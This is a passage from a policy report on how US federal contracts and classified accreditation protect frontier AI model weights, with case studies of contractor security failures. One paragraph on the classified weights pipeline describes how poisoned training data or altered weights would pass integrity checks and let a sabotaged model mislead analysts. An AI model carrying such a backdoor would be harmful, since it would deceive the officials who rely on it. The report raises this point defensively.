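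The narrower reporting duty leaves the same gap as DoD's clause when intruders copy a model from a separate research cluster. The June draft, read literally, would probably have required a developer that hosts an agency's chatbot to report such a theft, because the theft affected a company that handled government data. The final clause lets the developer stay silent if the theft posed no danger to that data. Mondaq says the June wording could have required notice of supply-chain incidents with no direct impact on government data, which explains why contractors wanted it changed. The theft of a model that agencies rely on would often be an incident of this kind.

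Critics also objected that the clause overrides the seller's standard terms, the usual starting point under FAR Part 12. GSA kept the override, showing that a buyer can write security duties into a commercial purchase despite objections. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), an article on reactions to the final version. Much of the other public criticism concerned the neutrality of model outputs.

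The clause adds little outside checking. The government may run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time, but these tests cover the model's answers, not the security of the servers. A contractor can show that it vetted its subcontractors by relying on their attestations and on existing FedRAMP or audit documents. Agencies still depend mainly on the FedRAMP assessor for an independent review of a developer's systems, and the assessor reviews only those inside the authorization boundary.

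### Whether low prices and speed weakened security

GSA had made frontier models widely available to agencies before it wrote the clause. In August and September 2025, it announced deals under which an entire agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for Government for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. OpenAI's offer was for one year, so it expired before the clause took effect unless the parties extended it.

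Prices this low remove most of the ordinary contractual penalty, because a developer loses almost no revenue if an agency cancels a $1 order. FedScoop reports that the final clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, after a termination for cause, at 25 percent of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order. An agency paying almost nothing would also be in a weak position to ask for costly extra protections.

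The developers presumably accepted these prices because they wanted users, future paid contracts and the reputation that comes with government use. Those benefits are worth far more than a dollar, and an agency can put them at risk by refusing to deploy a service that lacks FedRAMP authorization, so developers have a reason to pay for an assessment even when the first order brings in nothing. This pressure is strongest before the agency's staff come to depend on the product.

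Faster authorization probably helped more than it hurt, at least for agency data. A quick assessment at the Low level is better than none for an agency that would otherwise let its staff use the consumer version of the same chatbot. GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, claimed that 20x shortened authorization from months to a few weeks and gave a deeper understanding of providers' security choices. The reviews completed in the first pilot suggest that short reviews are feasible, but they do not show that short reviews find as many weaknesses as longer ones.

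The faster authorization path and the low prices gave developers no reason to secure their main stores of weights. A company can earn the authorization it needs for federal sales by improving the systems that serve federal users, and spending on security for its research cluster does not help it qualify. GSA could change this by requiring developers to protect every copy of the weights as a condition of its next round of deals, when they will want full prices.

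## Accreditation for classified networks

Before an AI model can run on a classified network, the government checks the cloud service that will host it, the company that operates the service, the staff who maintain it and the building that holds the servers. These checks go well beyond CMMC and FedRAMP, but most concern the classified installation, so they protect the copy of the model there and do little for the developer's other copies.

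Two DoD agencies do most of the checking. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the department's computing, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors that handle classified information. For data classified up to Secret, the process has six main parts:

| Check | What reviewers examine | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
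| Provisional authorization | Security controls of the cloud service | DISA, after an independent assessor's tests | One cloud service |
| Authority to operate | Risk of using that service for a particular job | An official of the DoD organization that will use it | One system |
| Facility clearance | Legal structure, record, need for access, senior managers | DCSA | The company, or the subsidiary that does the work |
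| Foreign-ownership review | Foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and customers | DCSA | The company |
| Personnel clearance | Citizenship and background | DCSA | One person |
| Approval of buildings | Locks, alarms, entry control | DCSA at contractor sites, DoD at its own | One room or building |

### Impact levels and cloud authorization

DoD grades cloud services by impact level (IL), which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. The public scale appears in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) and omits levels 1 and 3 because DoD merged them into levels 2 and 4.

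| Level | Data | Starting baseline | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data | FedRAMP Moderate | Any nationality |
| IL4 | CUI | FedRAMP Moderate plus DoD controls | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons," such as permanent residents |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus DoD controls | Same as IL4 |
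| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus DoD controls and a further set for classified systems | US citizens only |

A national security system is a government system for intelligence, military or similar functions. The Department of Defense requires these systems to run at Impact Level 5 (IL5) or higher, even when their data is unclassified.

To get a provisional authorization at IL4 or above, a provider needs a DoD organization to sponsor it. An independent assessor tests the service, and a DISA team reviews the results and judges the remaining risk. A senior DISA official then grants or refuses the authorization. At IL6, DCSA joins DISA in reviewing the assessor's report.

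Like FedRAMP, DISA authorizes specific services rather than whole providers. Google's IL5 authorization, for example, covers certain products and requires customers to set them up with Assured Workloads, a compliance tool, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. An application that runs on another company's authorized cloud inherits that cloud's controls but still needs its own authorization.

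Even approval for unclassified work can take months. DoD opened GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for data up to IL5. ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok joined the same day (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

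IL6 requires the provider to run the service on dedicated servers in a facility approved for classified work. The servers, storage and management tools must form a closed environment, which users reach through private connections such as SIPRNet, DoD's network for Secret data. DISA expects the result to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial service, so the commercial version keeps running elsewhere under its existing security rules.

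### The authority to operate

Before a DoD organization can use a service that has a provisional authorization, it must issue its own authority to operate, as a civilian agency must under FedRAMP. Under DoD's risk management framework, staff first rate the harm that a failure would cause. They select security controls to match, put them in place and have assessors test them. An authorizing official then accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and staff monitor the system for as long as it runs.

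How much the organization has to assess depends on what it buys. If it buys a finished chatbot, it mostly has to assess user accounts, connections and rules for staff. If it rents bare servers in a classified region and installs a model on them, it also has to assess the operating system, the software that runs the model and the storage that holds the weights.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that critics describe this process as slow and duplicative. DoD announced a replacement for the framework in September 2025. The new framework has five phases and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. Carroll's brief, published eleven months after the announcement, still treats the old framework as governing authorizations,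 so the change is evidently incomplete.

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that DoD is also testing AI agents that draft the compliance documents. Faster paperwork would let new models reach classified users sooner, and continuous monitoring could catch faults that a periodic review would miss, but neither changes which systems the authorizing official examines.

### Clearing the company, its staff and its buildings

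A facility clearance, despite its name, is a finding that a company may have access to classified information. Under the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR part 117), DCSA checks that the company is organized under US law, has a record of integrity and needs the access for government work. The senior manager, the security officer and the official who runs the insider threat program must hold personal clearances. The company can formally exclude other directors from access, and a parent company can exclude itself and leave the classified work to a cleared subsidiary.

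A company can apply for this clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. According to DISA, the IL6 process for a cloud provider without cleared facilities starts with a contract that generates a DD-254, the form that sets out the contract's security requirements. DCSA can then clear the facilities, and DISA can authorize the service only after that. DoD may therefore sign an agreement long before the model can run on the network.

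DCSA also examines whether a foreign owner could gain access to classified information or disrupt the work. The company fills in a form that covers foreign stakes of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and income from foreign customers, among other things. A foreign stake doesn't rule out a clearance. If the investor has a small share and no board seat, a board resolution denying the investor access may be enough. If a foreign parent controls the company, DCSA may require the parent to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

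This review matters for frontier developers because OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken money from funds backed by Gulf states. DISA separately reviews changes of ownership at cloud providers and asks for six months' notice, so that it can decide whether the authorization can continue and DoD users have time to retrieve their data.

The staff rules depend on what a person can access. Anyone at the provider with access to an IL6 system must be a US citizen, and most need at least a Secret clearance. Administrators whose mistakes could affect the whole government need a deeper background investigation. Cleaners who enter the server rooms need an investigation or an escort. But the researchers who trained the model need no clearance if they never access the classified system.

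The building rules are similarly narrow. DoD requires approved rooms wherever a company keeps classified material. A developer whose model runs in a cloud provider's classified region can often rely on the provider's rooms, in which case the inspection does not cover the developer's own offices and research data centers.

### How the intelligence agencies accredit systems

DISA's public guide covers classification levels only up to Secret. According to an older edition, the Department of Defense's *CC SRG*, DoD organizations follow other DoD policies for more sensitive missions, along with those of the intelligence agencies, which offer their own approved clouds above Secret.

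The intelligence agencies share a set of directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Directive 503 covers the authorization of computer systems, Directive 704 covers people's access to compartmented information, and Directive 705 covers the secure rooms in which they work. An official at the agency that will use a system authorizes it. The agencies are supposed to accept one another's assessments where they can, so a cloud provider doesn't have to start over with every customer.

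These checks resemble the ones at IL6, with stricter requirements for clearances and rooms. They also focus on protecting the government's secrets. An intelligence agency could negotiate for more, and Congress gave it an occasion to do so in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Section 6602 directs the intelligence community's chief information officer to give the agencies model contract terms for AI.

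The terms that Congress asked for have little to do with security, though. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), Congress asks for terms on data rights, less dependence on proprietary information, and competition between suppliers. The text does not mention how a supplier should protect its models. Agency heads receive the terms only "for consideration," and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that they are not mandatory. The officer who drafts them could add a clause on protecting model weights, but agencies could leave it out.

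Another part of section 6602 could increase the number of copies of model weights that need protection. It directs each agency's AI chief to adopt a policy that promotes sharing reusable AI components, including weights the agency has bought, with other intelligence agencies. Sharing saves money, and the recipients have their own accredited systems, but each agency that receives a copy adds administrators who could steal it.

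Section 6601 of the same act addresses the problem more directly by ordering the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale says the agency will share this guidance with private companies. Developers can ignore it unless a contract requires them to follow parts of it.

### The May 2026 agreements and "IL7"

On May 1, 2026, DoD announced agreements to run commercial AI on its IL6 and "IL7" networks. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026), it first named OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, then added Oracle later that day. Anthropic was not included because DoD had designated it a supply-chain risk.

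Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI have frontier models whose weights they keep secret, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large clouds that can host other companies' models. Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, said in an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that DoD also wanted open models. Accreditation can protect DoD's data and guard the installed copy of an open model against tampering, but it can't keep the model's weights secret, because anyone can download them.

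DoD's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, states that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on both kinds of network. It does not state that DoD had accredited every company's product. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight companies already had authorization and got no answer.

Two months later, DoD's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. The same article by Edwards cites a Defense One report that seven of the companies already had capabilities running at IL6 and IL7. Both statements could be right if those capabilities ran in separate classified systems rather than on GenAI.mil.

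The release doesn't define IL7 either, and the label isn't on DISA's public scale. DefenseScoop describes IL7 as the grade for top secret and other highly sensitive information, while Federal News Network writes of "highly restricted data." The companies' descriptions are consistent with DefenseScoop's. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle lists services at IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6 and names Top Secret and special access environments separately. When Google announced an IL6 authorization for its isolated cloud product, Palmer (2025), a Google executive, also mentioned a "Top Secret" accreditation but not an IL7 one.

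IL7 is therefore most likely an informal name for Top Secret networks, perhaps including the special programs that DoD opens to only a short list of people. If so, the rules for missions above Secret apply, rather than a new standard that DoD wrote for AI. Outsiders can see roughly what a provider must do for IL6 by reading its requirements, but they can't do this for IL7, so they can infer little from the higher number about how DoD protects a model there.

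The announcement included no security terms. Noury reported in Military Times that DoD did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms. OpenAI has published some language from its own DoD contract, but nothing in the May release suggests that any of the eight companies agreed to change how it protects models outside the classified networks.

### How Claude reached classified users

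Anthropic had reached classified networks before the May agreements, without building a classified data center. In November 2024, it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. Claude ran inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud, in an environment authorized at IL6.

Amazon provided the accredited servers. Its Secret Region appears as an IL6 infrastructure service in Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), a DoD list. Palantir provided its existing government customers and the software through which analysts used the model. Anthropic provided the model. Federal News Network describes Anthropic as the first AI company to deploy models on DoD's classified systems, although Microsoft had built an isolated version of GPT-4 for intelligence agencies earlier in 2024.

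This route saved Anthropic years of work, and it was reasonable for DoD too, since Amazon and Palantir already knew how to run classified systems. But it put the most demanding security duties on the companies that hosted the model rather than on Anthropic, which trained it.

### One set of weights, from training to a classified region

Suppose a developer trains a model for its ordinary customers and then agrees to supply it to a Secret network through a cloud provider. The weights first exist in the training cluster, which saves a copy at intervals in case the run crashes. The model contains no classified information at this point, so neither DISA nor DCSA has a reason to inspect the cluster, and the engineers who work on it don't need clearances.

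When training ends, the developer copies the weights into its main store. Its research teams take copies from there for experiments, and its commercial service does so to serve customers. The store's security may be excellent or poor, depending on how much the developer has chosen to spend. The classified contract doesn't change the store's security unless it includes a term covering it.

The developer then encrypts a copy of the file for the government, computes a digital fingerprint that will reveal any later change, and sends both to the cloud provider. This copy is somewhat better protected because the two companies will usually have agreed on how to handle it. If it passes through an unclassified government region, that region's controls also apply.

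Next, cleared staff move the copy into the classified region, typically on approved storage media or through a device that passes data in only one direction. They scan it for malicious software and compare the fingerprint. The weights are then kept on dedicated servers in guarded rooms, with no connection to the public internet, and the administrators are citizens who have had background checks. DISA's guide has no rules specific to model weights, but these general accreditation protections make the weights much harder to copy.

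Insiders remain a danger on classified networks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from them. A user who can only send questions to a model would find it harder to steal the weights than Manning did to copy documents, because the model's responses don't contain the weights. An administrator with direct access to the storage poses a greater risk, which clearance rules address better than most companies' ordinary hiring checks do.

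The original model is still in the commercial store, and its weights are identical to those of the classified copy. A foreign state that wants the model can therefore attack the developer's systems instead of the classified region. Those systems are connected to the internet and have many more users, and some of the staff have no security clearance. RAND warned that one weaker copy can undo the protection of all the others.

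Some invented numbers show how little the classified copy's security matters for theft. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance in a given year of stealing the weights from the developer's own systems and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the classified region. If the two risks are independent, the chance that it gets the weights from at least one place is:

1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8 percent

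Making the classified region perfectly secure would lower the overall risk of losing the model from 20.8 to 20 percent. Halving the risk at the developer's own systems, from 20 to 10 percent, would lower the overall risk to 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent. DoD focuses on the classified region because its secrets are there. This makes sense for protecting the secrets but barely changes the risk of losing the model.

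Upstream tampering also threatens DoD's own secrets. If an attacker poisons the training data or alters the weights before the developer computes the fingerprint, the file will still pass the check at the classified region, because the fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the developer sent. Isolation would make it harder for a sabotaged model to send secrets to the attacker over the internet, but the model could still give analysts bad answers. DoD would have to test the model for hidden behavior or check how the developer trained it.

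If the government tunes the model on classified data, it has to treat the tuned weights as classified and keep them on the classified network. Someone who stole weights from commercial storage would not get the tuned version but would still get the underlying general-purpose model, which is probably what a rival state would want most.

### Whether clearances improve security across the company

Classified work could still make the developer's other copies of its model safer. DCSA reviews the ownership of the whole company, so it may discover that an investor's board rights could also give the investor influence over research. The company might then restrict that investor's access to information more broadly than DCSA requires.

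The most useful effect of accreditation is probably contact with counterintelligence officials. Cleared companies have to run an insider-threat program and report any suspicious approach made to a cleared employee, and DCSA passes on information about foreign targeting. At IL6, DISA also requires the provider to have at least five people with the deeper background investigation so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. A security chief who learns there that a foreign service is recruiting AI engineers can warn the whole company in general terms, even if he can't repeat the details.

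The cloud rules also affect security slightly beyond the classified servers. DISA includes the provider's organization, corporate network and security policies in the authorization boundary because a service inherits weaknesses from the company that runs it. The classified version is also supposed to closely match the commercial one, so a provider that fixes a design flaw for DoD has good reason to fix it for everyone. Both effects are stronger for a developer that runs its own authorized service than for one that gives its weights to Amazon or Microsoft.

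Microsoft's experience suggests that these benefits have limits. It was already running a cloud for Secret data when hackers linked to China obtained one of its signing keys in 2023 and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The hackers broke into its commercial email service, a kind of system that classified accreditation mostly does not cover. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

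Microsoft's case alone can't settle whether classified work improves a company's security, since Microsoft might have been even less secure without it. A fair test would compare the security of developers' research clusters before and after they obtained clearances, using audit results that companies normally keep confidential. DoD could ask for those results when it sponsors a developer for a clearance, since that is when the developer most wants its approval.

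## Who checks compliance, and what happened with earlier contractors

Defense contractors and cloud providers have had to follow federal cybersecurity rules for about a decade or more. Many did not fully comply, and in the best-documented cases the government learned of the problem from an employee, a customer or a journalist rather than from a routine assessment.

### Ways of checking

| Method | Who does it | What it can find | What it can miss |
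|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | Anything its staff know, including shortcuts | Problems that staff overlook or prefer not to report |
| Private assessment | A certified firm that the company hires and pays | Missing controls within the agreed scope | Systems outside the scope, changes after the visit |
| Government assessment | DoD staff | The same, with better knowledge of foreign hackers | Most contractors, for lack of assessors |
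| Continuous monitoring | Software that the provider sets up | A changed setting or missing update, often within a day | Anything nobody set it up to measure |
| Incident reports | The company, after a break-in | Weaknesses that an attacker used | Break-ins that nobody notices or has to report |

A company's own staff know its systems best but have a reason to score them generously. DoD's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives every self-assessed score a confidence level of "Low." Cybersecurity Dive reported that in a 2026 survey by CyberSheath, a consulting firm, only about two-thirds of contractors that had submitted scores that year were very or extremely confident in them.

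Private assessors are more independent, but an assessor that often fails its clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation is supposed to limit this problem, but Mondaq reports that a DoD audit found gaps in how the program vetted assessors. There may also be too few assessors. DoD relies on about 200,000 companies, and *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that DoD had not documented what it would do if private assessors could not meet demand.

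Government assessors do not take fees from the contractors they assess. DoD's assessment center is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which says the center also assesses the private assessors.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to DoD between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls*. Incident reports show where security failed in practice, but their number is a weak measure of how secure contractors were, because a company with poor monitoring may not notice attacks and so have nothing to report.

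### What the auditors found

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many contractors meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. The best evidence comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), which summarizes five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. The auditors tested selected requirements that they considered especially important.

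The five audits found basic security failures. Four found contractors that didn't enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix known vulnerabilities, and four found unprotected CUI on removable media such as USB drives. The 2020 audit, which concerned DoD's AI data and technology, covered only two contractors but led to 14 recommendations.

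All five audits found that DoD's contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied. The DoD Office of Inspector General made 116 recommendations to those officials. In October 2023, 24 were still open, some after four years. DoD had introduced a rule on assessments in 2020, but the office noted in 2022 that the rule didn't apply to existing contracts, so weaknesses under those contracts could go undetected.

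The auditors examined only 29 contractors and did not choose them to represent the whole industry, so we can't use their findings to estimate what share of contractors fails. The audits do show that companies could hold DoD contracts for years without basic protections and without anyone at DoD noticing. According to GAO, the 2019 audit led DoD to create CMMC. When DoD suspended the program's outside assessments in 2026, it went back to relying mainly on contractors' own statements about their compliance, which the audits had shown to be unreliable.

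### The penalties and what the government must prove

In a June 2022 memo, DoD reminded contracting officers that a contractor without a plan to implement NIST SP 800-171, or one that makes no progress on its plan, may be in material breach of contract. The officer can then withhold progress payments, decline to extend the contract, or terminate all or part of it. If the government terminates for default, it can generally charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

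The government can also exclude a company from new federal contracts, either by suspending it during an investigation or by debarring it, usually for up to three years. Officials may use this power only to protect the government from an irresponsible supplier, so a company that fixes the problem and replaces the managers responsible can often avoid exclusion. The power to designate a company a supply-chain risk has a separate legal basis.

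The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, which the inspector general put at up to $27,018 in 2023. The government must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The contractor asked for federal money, or caused someone else to ask for it.
- The claim, or a statement supporting it, was false. An invoice can be false if it conceals a breach of an important contract term.
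- The contractor knew this, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government doesn't need to prove that it intended to defraud anyone.
- The falsehood was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

Materiality is often the hardest element to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim while actually knowing that the contractor broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Failing to check does not count as actual knowledge. But if an inspector reports a violation and DoD keeps paying in full, the contractor can cite those payments in its defense, which could weaken a later lawsuit.

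Under the False Claims Act, private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered, generally 15 to 30 percent. In October 2021, the Justice Department began a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to apply the act to contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

### MORSECORP, Raytheon and the odds of being caught

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, told DoD in January 2021 that it scored 104 for compliance with NIST SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. That meant it had lost 252 of the 313 possible points, or about 80 percent, rather than the 6 implied by the score it had reported.

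The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts when it settled for $4.6 million, according to *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. It also admitted using an email host without ensuring that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its self-assessed score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

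The consultant found the problem but reported it to MORSECORP, which had hired him. The government learned of it because the company's head of security filed a whistleblower suit in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The whistleblower received $851,000. MORSECORP's incorrect score stayed in DoD's database for 29 months.

Raytheon's case also began with an insider, a former director of engineering who sued in 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the government alleged that Raytheon had used a noncompliant internal development system for work on 29 DoD contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021, and that the system lacked a written security plan. The settlement did not establish liability.

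Of the $8.4 million settlement, $4.2 million was restitution, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, has annual sales of more than $80 billion, so the whole settlement cost less than an hour's sales. In another large settlement that year, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net agreed to pay $11.25 million while denying the allegations, Alston & Bird reports.

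Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Settles Another Cyber FCA Suit* (2025) counts Raytheon's settlement as the tenth under the initiative. Ten settlements in about three and a half years is a weak deterrent. If one in ten of DoD's 200,000 contractors were in serious breach (an invented share, used for illustration), there would be 20,000 companies in breach and one settlement for every 2,000. If each settlement cost $4.6 million, as MORSECORP's did, the expected penalty would be $2,300 per company in breach. By comparison, the five-person contractor who testified to Congress had been quoted nearly $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment.

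This estimate is rough because not all ten settlements involved defense contractors, other suits were probably still under seal, and legal fees and lost contracts add to the cost of being caught. But the penalty would have to be nearly 90 times higher to match the cost of complying. Most contractors that comply presumably do so because they want to keep their customers, fear being hacked or take the rules seriously.

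### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

When a user logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email service accepts any pass with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can sign their own passes and open mailboxes without a password.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals in May and June 2023. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

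The attack depended on several mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw made the business email service accept passes signed with the consumer key, which gave the hackers access to government mail.

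The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, on June 15, 2023. It was able to because it paid for a premium license with more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but it still didn't know when the Board reported nine months later, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation. It soon realized the explanation was inaccurate but didn't correct the post until March 2024.

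The Board found that government compliance requirements did not consistently require good management of signing keys, so a provider could pass its assessments with a serious weakness. The authorization boundary probably contributed, since an assessor examining a government email service had little reason to inspect an old key for consumer accounts. Microsoft's own monitoring also failed. Google, by contrast, had redesigned its identity system after hackers from China broke into the company in 2009, and it replaced keys automatically where possible.

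The Board recommended special reviews of FedRAMP-authorized services in high-impact cases and a yearly federal check of major cloud providers' security practices, with published results. It also asked officials to consider contract terms requiring providers to report suspected state attacks on their infrastructure and corporate systems. GSA's much narrower 2026 AI clause requires reports only when an incident may affect government data.

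After the attack, Microsoft gave federal agencies the more detailed logs at no extra charge, and NIST added a control for identity systems to its security catalog in November 2023. Agencies kept buying from Microsoft. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, which ended the government's most thorough public review of such failures.

### Engineers in China and "digital escorts"

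In July 2025, the investigative news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain DoD cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held IL4 and IL5 data, and DoD's cloud rules on access to data at those levels stated that "No Foreign persons may have such access."

Microsoft had US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, carry out foreign engineers' instructions. An engineer filed a request, met the escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the DoD system. One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour, with technical skills preferred but not required. An escort at that company said his team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions with engineers in China every month and couldn't tell whether a command was malicious.

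Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and its US staff reviewed requests. A former vice president who had helped develop the system said audit logs and other controls left little risk. ProPublica found no case of anyone using the arrangement for an attack. But federal guidance on escorting maintenance workers required escorts to be technically qualified, and Microsoft's escorts often weren't.

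In this case, the rule was reasonably clear and the systems were inside the boundary, but the checking failed. Microsoft's security documents would have gone to an outside auditor, to FedRAMP and to DISA, but John Sherman, DoD's former chief information officer, said he had not known about the arrangement and probably should have. Microsoft said it had disclosed it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DoD and found no mention of China or foreign engineers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan's account of escorts vague.

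The reviewers could have uncovered the arrangement by asking who wrote the commands that escorts typed. Microsoft could also argue from the rule's wording that an engineer who never touched the system did not have "access" to it. A rule covering anyone who directs changes to the system would have removed that excuse.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for DoD systems within days of the first report. Its engineers in India and the European Union had also worked on DoD systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain DoD systems, but DoD then told ProPublica that it might still accept the risk of using them with escorts. In September, DoD banned technology vendors from using staff based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).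 Congress included a similar ban in that year's defense authorization act.

### What the record predicts for AI developers

If DoD relies on a frontier developer's own assessment, it should expect some of the answers to be too favorable, even about the systems that hold government data. It will probably learn of a serious breach from one of the developer's employees. The whistleblower in the Raytheon case received 18 percent of the settlement. The same share of a $10 million settlement would be $1.8 million, which is a strong incentive for most engineers but a weaker one for AI researchers who own valuable shares in their employer.

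An employee can bring such a case only if the company misled the government about something that mattered to payment. An engineer who finds model weights on a poorly protected research server has no claim if the contract covers only a separate enclave, but could sue if it covered every copy of the weights. Broader security terms would therefore have the underrated benefit of adding a check that needs no government inspectors, because the developer would know that any of its staff might sue.

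The escort case is a warning about staff access at frontier developers, which employ many foreign researchers. Most of these researchers are no threat, but a developer can describe their roles in a security plan without disclosing who can copy the weights or from where. An assessor should ask for those details and check the answers against access logs.

The financial penalty could in theory be larger for an AI developer than for most earlier contractors. If a court decided that the work under a $200 million agreement was worthless to DoD, triple damages would be $600 million. Raytheon's settlement suggests that the real figure would be far lower, since the government usually receives something useful for its money. On a civilian agency's $1 order, triple damages would be $3, and the developer would also owe a penalty for each false claim.

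Frontier AI developers differ from earlier contractors most in their motives. The earlier contractors were guarding the government's information, while a developer's weights are its own most valuable asset, and it would lose business if a competitor obtained them. A developer therefore has a better reason to protect its weights than MORSECORP had to protect Army data, though it has less reason to pay for defenses against harms that would fall mostly on the country.

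Theft of model weights could be harder to detect, however. The State Department detected the 2023 attack because the hackers left traces in its own mailbox logs. If a foreign state copied weights from a developer's research cluster, no customer would see anything unusual, so the government would depend on the developer to notice and report the theft.

Checking compliance is much easier with frontier developers because there are so few of them. DoD can't send its own assessors to 200,000 companies, but it could send them to each frontier developer every year for less than the cost of restarting CMMC's outside assessments across the defense industry. It would first need contracts that give the assessors access to the systems where the weights are kept.

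## What the 2025 defense AI contracts required

In 2025, DoD signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which gave it a chance to demand inspections and protection for model weights from four frontier developers at once. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. The released text lists in some detail what the developers had to deliver, and OpenAI has published some of the limits on how DoD may use its models. Much less is known publicly about how the developers had to secure their own systems, partly because DoD redacted large sections of the documents.

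### The money and the term

DoD announced the first agreement, with OpenAI, in June 2025 as a project worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for office work and combat operations, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. On July 14, DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to all four companies with the same ceiling for each. CDAO wanted to speed up DoD's adoption of AI, including "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps. All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*, so the standard DFARS clauses apply only if the parties wrote them in.

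A ceiling is the most that DoD may spend, and DoD initially committed far less. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. HigherGov lists the same amount for Anthropic. It later listed one dollar more for OpenAI, so either DoD had added almost nothing or the entry omits later spending.

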